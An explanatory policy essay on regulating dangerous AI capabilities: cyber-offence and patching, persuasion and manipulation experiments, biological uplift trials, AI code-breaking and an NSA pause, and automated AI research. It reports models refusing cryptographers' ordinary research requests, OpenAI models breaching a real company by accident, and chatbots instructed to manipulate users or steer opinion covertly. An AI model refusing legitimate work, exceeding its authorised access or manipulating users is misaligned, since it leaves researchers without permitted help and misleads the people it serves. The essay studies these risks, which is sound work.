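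Criminals have begun to use AI agents more widely, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Their attacks are faster and more thorough than those by people alone, but they exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw.

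Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because a criminal who switches from attacking companies by hand to using an AI agent adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks without changing the total. The NCSC expects the total to rise too, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented increase in the coming months.

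### More flaws found, and more to repair

Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, as Martin reported in September. In November Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

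These patches are good evidence that AI is helping defenders as well as attackers. They don't show how many serious flaws remain, or how many organisations have installed the patches.

Almost any recent model can help search for security weaknesses. AISI had several frontier models look for them in a test copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing.

Fixing software flaws is harder to speed up than finding them, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that frontier models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

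A more lasting defence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot fail in a particular way.

A better hacking model cannot find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out, though it may well find one that earlier searches missed. But each proof covers only the property that someone chose to state, so a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not show that it encrypts data correctly. Proofs about software also do not protect a company whose employee gives away a password.

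Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that AI will help attackers more for now, mainly because of how attack and defense differ rather than because of the models themselves. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked and can try something else if it hasn't, which makes hacking easy to automate. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and has to apply it to systems that people are using. A bad patch can take down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack, so someone has to approve each change and take responsibility for it.

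Chismon's argument applies best to installing patches and responding to intruders. It applies less well to finding flaws before software goes on sale, when the developer can test as aggressively as an attacker without disturbing customers. Horne has said that AI's long-term effect on security could be positive if technology suppliers use it this way, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

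### Why so much depends on patching

Once a flaw is public, an organisation is exposed from the time attackers have a working exploit until it installs the patch. Counting both delays from the day the flaw becomes public:

days exposed = days until the patch is installed − days until an exploit exists

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 25 days to write an exploit. The hospital is exposed for 5 days. If a model lets attackers write the exploit in one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though it installs patches as fast as before. If the hospital could install the patch within a day, it would not be exposed at all.

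Epoch AI's finding about exploits matters even if the models add little to the search for new flaws, because attackers can do a great deal of damage with known flaws that many organisations are slow to patch. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

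When a flaw is not yet public, there is no patch to install, so it helps defenders to find the flaw before attackers do. They are more likely to do so if they get access to an AI model first.

### What a head start is worth

A temporary restriction could give defenders time to repair flaws. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to seven months and described it as preparation time for defenders. The value of that time depends on how many flaws they can repair in it.

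In an invented example, a new model could find 6,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can fix 500 a month. After a six-month restriction, 3,000 flaws would remain for anyone else with a similar model to find. If the government paid for enough extra maintainers to double the repair rate, they could fix all 6,000 in the same six months. Extending the restriction to a year would also give maintainers time to fix them all, but only if no other developer caught up in the meantime.

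The head start works only if defenders have the model while others do not. Project Glasswing met this condition, at least for its members. The June order did not, because Anthropic had to switch Mythos 5 off for defenders too. A restriction should also end on a fixed date or once maintainers have made a set number of repairs. Its benefit shrinks as repairs get done and competitors catch up, but it continues to burden legitimate users.

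Defenders who find thousands of flaws but don't fix them create a list that any spy agency would want to steal. Maintainers' capacity to fix flaws should therefore grow along with the number of people searching for them.

### How strong is the case for putting cyber-offence first?

The tests give governments good reason to examine every new frontier model's hacking ability before release. Two OpenAI models can now take over a reasonably secure simulated network without human help, and OpenAI's models have broken into a real company by accident. Few other dangers of AI have been shown so directly. There is also a good case for letting defenders use the strongest cyber functions for a few months before the public can.

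The case for a long or general restriction is much weaker. The attacks that the NCSC has seen rely on cheap models and known weaknesses, so keeping the best closed models from the public would have prevented few of them, while better patching would have prevented nearly all. No known AI-assisted attack has come close to the level of harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to address. That might be because the most capable models have had safeguards and limited access, so it does not prove that they would be harmless without those protections.

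The most useful measure would be how many days organisations stay exposed, tracked separately for hospitals, utilities, small businesses and large companies. If most began installing patches before attackers had working exploits, giving defenders a head start would add little, and the case for restricting cyber-offence first would be much weaker. If exposure kept growing despite faster fixes, or if AI agents began to breach organisations that patch promptly and monitor their networks, governments would have a reason to keep the strongest models restricted for longer.

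## Does AI persuasion belong on the list?

Using AI to change a voter's mind may not be wrong, unlike using it to break into a company's network without permission. Candidates, charities and friends all try to persuade people. A regulator who wants to restrict AI persuasion therefore has to say which kind of influence is harmful, and then find out whether it works on people outside a paid experiment.

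### Argument, manipulation and slower influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, which the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it explains why one pension fund charges less than another, and manipulation when it invents a deadline to rush the user into signing, even if the fund is a good one.

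A rule against manipulation can target the method of persuasion. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Honest argument should face a lighter rule, such as a duty to disclose who is paying for it.

Some influence does not depend on a persuasive conversation. Someone can use a model to write thousands of social media posts that make a fringe opinion look popular. No single post has to convince anyone, so testing the model's persuasiveness would reveal little, and the platforms that carry the posts can more easily notice accounts working together. A companion chatbot might influence a lonely person through a year of daily conversations, mostly because that person has come to trust it. To regulate that, officials would need to know how the product treats its users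 over months. Researchers have much less evidence about either kind of influence than about single conversations.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared these participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

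The models shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The team also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- Size: a tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points.
- Post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text: two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this respect were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.
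- Prompting: models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
- Personalisation: giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

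The researchers also built a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Greater persuasiveness often came with more errors. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of claims across all the models as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. They may occur because a model that has to produce dozens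 of claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

### Elections, experts and donations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to short conversations with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They report that these conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

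Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This might have made them more resistant than an unsuspecting user, but they had also agreed to sit through the argument.

Models can also persuade better than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with canvassers from a fundraising firm and with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more.

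The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The models apparently won because they could make more claims in the time available.

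People also act on what models tell them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had a sizeable effect on whether participants signed petitions, counting only those who completed every step. But a large change in opinion does not reliably predict a change in behaviour, and the fact-heavy approach that shifts opinions best is less effective at getting people to act politically.

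Most of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

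### Does manipulation work better than argument?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them. A third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

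In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one such technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model given no such instruction. Both changed more minds about public policy than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people was associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

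Manipulation made more difference on some other measures. The model told to manipulate was better than the other model at strengthening people's existing views about an investment and at reversing their preference for a supplement. The models had the greatest effect in finance and the smallest in health. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A regulator therefore cannot measure manipulation once and assume the result holds for every country and subject.

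The study probably understates what a determined manipulator could achieve, because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm. It does not cover romance or companionship, where manipulation may matter most. But the study gives little reason to think telling a model to manipulate makes it far more dangerous than giving it a goal and letting it argue.

### What happens in ordinary use

The closest thing to a real-world test is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built to resemble ChatGPT. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income,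 a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and then each person in one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the question had been a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21 per cent of people to the chatbot's side. The estimate for the covert version was 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

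The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers chose a topic that comes up when people discuss work or money. After five weeks they added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw a mention.

Lack of exposure does not explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers could estimate the effect on those people:

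0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Timing probably explains some of the gap, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. A passing mention is also weaker than a sustained argument. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

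Some users rated the covert version of the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used its chatbot to persuade more aggressively might change more minds, but it would also be more likely to get caught and lose customers.

The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, so covert persuasion might be even weaker in a heated election. However, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade or give it slanted sources. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, too short to measure the effect of relying on the same chatbot for ten years.

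### Why reach matters more than skill

Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The experiments measured opinions, petitions and donations, so they cannot show how many votes such conversations change. A rough formula shows what someone would need to know:

votes changed = people reached × share who change their vote × share of the effect that lasts

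Suppose a campaign gets 200,000 voters into a long conversation with a chatbot, which changes the votes of 10 per cent of them, and 15 per cent of that effect survives until polling day:

200,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 3,000 votes

A model twice as persuasive would change 6,000 votes, while the original model would change 60,000 if it reached 4 million people. Either figure could decide a close election. But a capability test measures only persuasiveness, and a campaign can increase its audience far more than a developer can increase a model's persuasiveness.

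Few people currently seem to seek out political conversations with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. People who bring up politics also tend to be the most engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

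### Why companies and governments disagree

OpenAI used to track persuasion. The highest threshold in the first version of its framework, quoted by thezvi, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Even the most persuasive models in the 2026 experiments fell well short of that. After talking to one, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy said they supported it, but they did so only in answer to a survey question.

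When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, it said it would rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. thezvi agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thinks OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion on its list for further research.

European law has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU Code and California's law, covers harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability tiers and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable ones for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the EU more detail, since the published document is only a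 summary.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where it is also labelled "exploratory". The company recommends moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold. It argues that the harm would build up slowly and that society could defend itself, so stricter security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile. Google shares much of OpenAI's reasoning but still tests for the ability before release. xAI also does this testing, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

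Governments disagree about including persuasion because they have different aims. The EU makes developers assess manipulation because its law covers harm to society as a whole. US officials have focused on what a foreign adversary could do with a model. Their classified benchmark leaves out persuasion, and the November chip rule exempts video recommendation software.

### The arguments for leaving it out

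It is hard to decide how persuasive a model must be to count as dangerous. A ban on any model that shifted opinion by more than 10 points in the 2025 experiments would cover the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 11.8, and GPT-4.5, which scored 10.5, but not Grok 3, at 9.1, or the older GPT-4o, at 8.6. But a different prompt can change a model's score by more than the 1.4-point gap between GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Nobody has shown how much harm a 10-point shift in a survey does, and most of that shift later fades.

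Restricting only the most advanced models would also miss many persuasive ones. The small Llama model became competitive with a leading commercial model after researchers gave it a way to choose its best reply. A propagandist could do the same with a model they had already downloaded, which no government could recall.

In the United States, the First Amendment is a further obstacle because it protects political speech most strongly. It can also protect false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. A campaign that uses a model to write its arguments is still speaking, and voters have an interest in hearing it. A limit on persuasiveness would penalise speech for being convincing, and the most persuasive method in these experiments was to supply factual claims, some of which were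 wrong.

The free-speech objection is weaker against narrower rules. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so the government can punish someone who uses a chatbot to cheat investors. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld rules requiring disclosure. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech.

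### The arguments for including it

Supporters of including persuasion worry mainly about who controls it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. A company that changed its chatbot's instructions more carefully could reach millions of people in private conversations at almost no cost, which no newspaper owner or team of canvassers can do.

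Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion for their authority. Ideally voters weigh the evidence for many positions, but they can do this only if the information is reliable. Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at judging whether information was reliable. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

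Equal access to persuasive AI would not remove the danger. If rival campaigns use the same company's model, the company can decide which positions the model will argue for. This gives a few developers political power that tests of hacking or biological knowledge would not detect.

These are good reasons to require developers to study persuasion and to put it on a public list of risks, but they do not justify withholding a model. The field experiment is evidence that persuasive skill has much less effect when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. A model's other abilities are also too useful to give up for a danger that depends mostly on how somebody deploys the model.

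### Rules that would fit better

An export control would be a poor tool for stopping people from manipulating voters with AI, because it would not restrict a domestic campaign or the developer itself.

Covert steering by a developer is easier to address with audits. Hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can send the same questions every week and check whether the answers become more political. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. Auditors would have to use ordinary customer accounts, because a company might otherwise give them a version that steers users less. They would also need some accounts with a long history, since chatbots often adapt to what they know about a user. A law could also require developers to disclose any instruction to favour a party or policy.

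Labels that identify messages as AI-generated would probably do less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. Accuracy matters more because listeners are bad at judging it. Developers could test how often a model makes false claims when someone tells it to persuade, and publish the results, as they already do for other kinds of error.

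Limiting political chatbots to replies of about 50 words would remove most of their persuasive advantage over people, if the 2026 results hold elsewhere. The limit would also stop them from giving a full answer to a voter who wanted one, and a US court might well strike it down.

Financial regulators already police how people sell investments and could apply the same rules to chatbots. Finance would be a sensible place to start because Gemini 3 Pro had the most influence there. Developers can close accounts that produce coordinated posts, but only platforms can act when the propagandist runs an open-weight model.

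Studies of companion chatbots need to run longer than any study of political persuasion so far. Researchers would have to follow users for a year or more and compare them with similar people who do not use a companion. They could measure whether users spend more money, see fewer friends or come to share the chatbot's opinions. Regulators could require the largest companies to give researchers access for these studies, with users' consent.

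## Biological weapons, code-breaking and automated AI research

One person with a biological weapon could kill thousands, whereas a campaign needs a large audience to swing an election with a persuasive chatbot. Nearly every list of dangerous capabilities therefore includes help with biological weapons. Hardly any list includes code-breaking, yet by December 2026 the US government had reportedly asked AI companies to stop working on it. Several lists include automated AI research, but the companies doing it have set most of the limits themselves.

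### What novices can do with a model's help

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI models' knowledge of biology helps people with little training. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

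For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 people recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. They had to choose their own methods and materials. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

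| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference among regular attenders is statistically significant. So few people finished the central tasks that the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. People with AI did get further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

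The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for others, and novices had no good way to tell which advice was wrong. Text was also a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

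These results don't show that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent on the central tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the study had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier, and warn against treating the result as a worst case. However, they provided an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

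Both trials tested novices, and experts may benefit more. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions, and they cite research in which AI helped trained scientists work faster. OpenAI's highest threshold for biological weapons concerns an expert who develops a dangerous new weapon, so results from undergraduates provide little evidence about whether a model has reached it.

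### Why developers restrict it anyway

Even a modest increase in success matters if the harm is large enough. Suppose 100 people a year try to start a pandemic, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a successful attempt kills a million people. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected number of additional deaths is:

100 × (0.000014 − 0.00001) × 1,000,000 = 400 a year

All of these inputs are invented except the 1.4, which comes from single laboratory tasks and may not apply to a whole attack. But the example shows why developers might take precautions before anyone has shown a large effect.

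Several AI developers took precautions in 2025 against the risk that their models could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards and security to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability, also as a precaution. Google DeepMind added protections to a version of Gemini 2.5 after it reached an early-warning level.

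Such protections can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological requests. As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though only to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Governments have mostly restricted the physical means of making biological weapons. US export rules already cover dangerous pathogens and some of the equipment for producing them, and making a biological weapon is a crime. Unlike a hacker, who may need only a computer, a biological attacker who gets good advice from a model still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which gives the authorities other chances to intervene.

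This difference may help explain why hacking rather than biology led to the first export control on a model. The June order also followed a specific demonstration by Amazon's researchers, and nobody could safely give an equally clear demonstration with a pathogen. Officials were already focused on cyber capability, too.

If officials had ranked capabilities by the worst harm they could cause, biology would probably have come first. Strong biological safeguards don't fully explain why it didn't, because FAR.AI found that some other companies' models were cheap to jailbreak, yet the government issued no public order against them.

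An export control would not have suited the danger well anyway, since an attacker could be a citizen and a pandemic would cross borders. Refusing a narrow set of requests from everyone makes more sense. It probably also inconveniences fewer people than the cyber safeguards do, because ordinary programming resembles hacking much more than ordinary biology resembles weapons work.

### What AI has done to encryption

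When someone opens a banking website, their computer and the bank's agree on a secret key without having shared any secret beforehand. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the product may take longer than the age of the universe. The widely used RSA system depends on this problem, and another family of systems uses elliptic curves.

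Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that AI might break the assumption that they are. Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer would break it, and they have designed "post-quantum" replacements based on other problems. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions.

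AI produced four kinds of result in 2026, and they threaten different things.

HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard for digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had spent 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits makes an attack 2<sup>64</sup> times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No data was at risk because nobody had deployed it.

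The work on older RSA keys affects systems still in use. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that in September, engineers at the software company Cognition and at Anthropic used AI agents to factor numbers of 862 and 896 bits. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. The Anthropic engineer said that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys. Modern websites generally use at least 2,048 bits, which are far harder to factor by the same method.

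On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes encryption faster. An attacker would need a large quantum computer to use it. A panel of cryptographers concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the main US post-quantum standards, though they expect the attack to improve. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) stresses that the algorithm concerns the new generation of cryptographic puzzles, not the ones that protect most data today.

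On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced the most serious discovery, which is also the one the public knows least about. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, but they withheld their methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

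According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That account fits the joint statement if the weaknesses make an attack easier but not yet practical.

### The request to stop

In the summer, the companies began telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress, and the administration asked them to pause, VandeHei writes. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei did not know whether every company had agreed, but Reuters reported the same day that all three had, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November, according to the summary of Reuters' report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA has since said that it isn't slowing AI.

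The NSA is also considering formal rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. The NSA would also see significant findings first. Since clearances normally go only to US citizens, the clearance requirement would exclude many of the companies' researchers.

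The government's other restrictions have concerned models that a company was selling or preparing to release. In this case, officials wanted companies to stop using any model to study code-breaking, even models they never sold. Officials seem to have achieved this quickly, without a licence requirement or a published order. They had to persuade only three companies, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, points out that code-breaking was always a tiny part of those companies' work. The companies might have resisted a request to stop something more profitable.

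The pause has no published terms or end date, so outsiders cannot check what it covers. It also does not stop the models from improving. Training a model to be better at mathematics probably also makes it better at breaking codes, even if nobody asks it to break one. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, warns that if the companies later resumed the work, systems might break rather quickly.

### Does a pause make people safer?

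The best argument for a pause is that replacing encryption takes time, and if a pause delays a practical attack until most organisations have done it, it prevents a great deal of harm. In June, the White House budget office told federal agencies to speed up their move to post-quantum systems (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In early December, Apple, Microsoft and six other companies joined the government in urging organisations to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

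A pause gives less protection to data that someone has already intercepted. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs three years to replace its encryption. Records it sends just before the switch are safe only if nobody can break the old system for the next 23 years. No plausible pause lasts that long, so the hospital's best protection is to switch sooner.

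The case against a pause is that cryptographers learn which systems to trust by attacking them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography, and the joint statement cites her warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The attack on HAWK supports her first point, because it came before anyone relied on the system. Companies that stop looking for weaknesses also cannot tell the public what to replace next. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness, which is sensible if nobody can be sure which algorithm will fail.

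Much of the burden may fall on academic researchers. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that models have begun refusing his colleagues' ordinary research requests, including some the models would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could strangle independent research, which he says the NSA has sought to do at various times over the past half-century. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) found that industry figures and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security.

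The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it sees a flaw first, it may want to use it before telling anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless thinks the government is right to set the rules.

There is a good case for keeping a working attack on widely used encryption secret until people have had time to switch. That requires limits on particular findings, with a deadline for disclosure and someone outside the NSA to enforce it. The case for requiring security clearances for everyone in a field is much weaker, because the requirement would exclude many of the people who find flaws before attackers do.

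### Why automated AI research might come first

Those who want to restrict automated AI research argue first that it speeds up progress in everything else. A model that improves AI models will eventually produce ones that are better at hacking, biology and code-breaking. If the new models are also better at AI research, they could in turn produce still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Defenders and regulators would then have less time to respond to each new danger.

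Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build a new generation of model, and each generation lets it build the next in two-thirds of the time. The total time can never exceed:

12 + 8 + 5.3 + 3.6 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

Taken literally, this means an unlimited number of generations within three years, which won't happen because experiments take time and developers need chips. But the first four generations would take only 29 months, so a regulator who expected one a year would be badly behind. If AI instead doubled the speed of research once and then stopped helping, the pace would hold at one generation every six months.

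Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Good ideas may get harder to find, or a shortage of chips may cancel out the benefit of having more researchers. Restricting the ability would also hinder work in medicine and AI safety, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, which those fields use too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

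Anthropic has the best public evidence of any developer, because it has let METR, a research organisation, examine its models and some of its private data.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's June release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too few and too easy to show the limit of its abilities.

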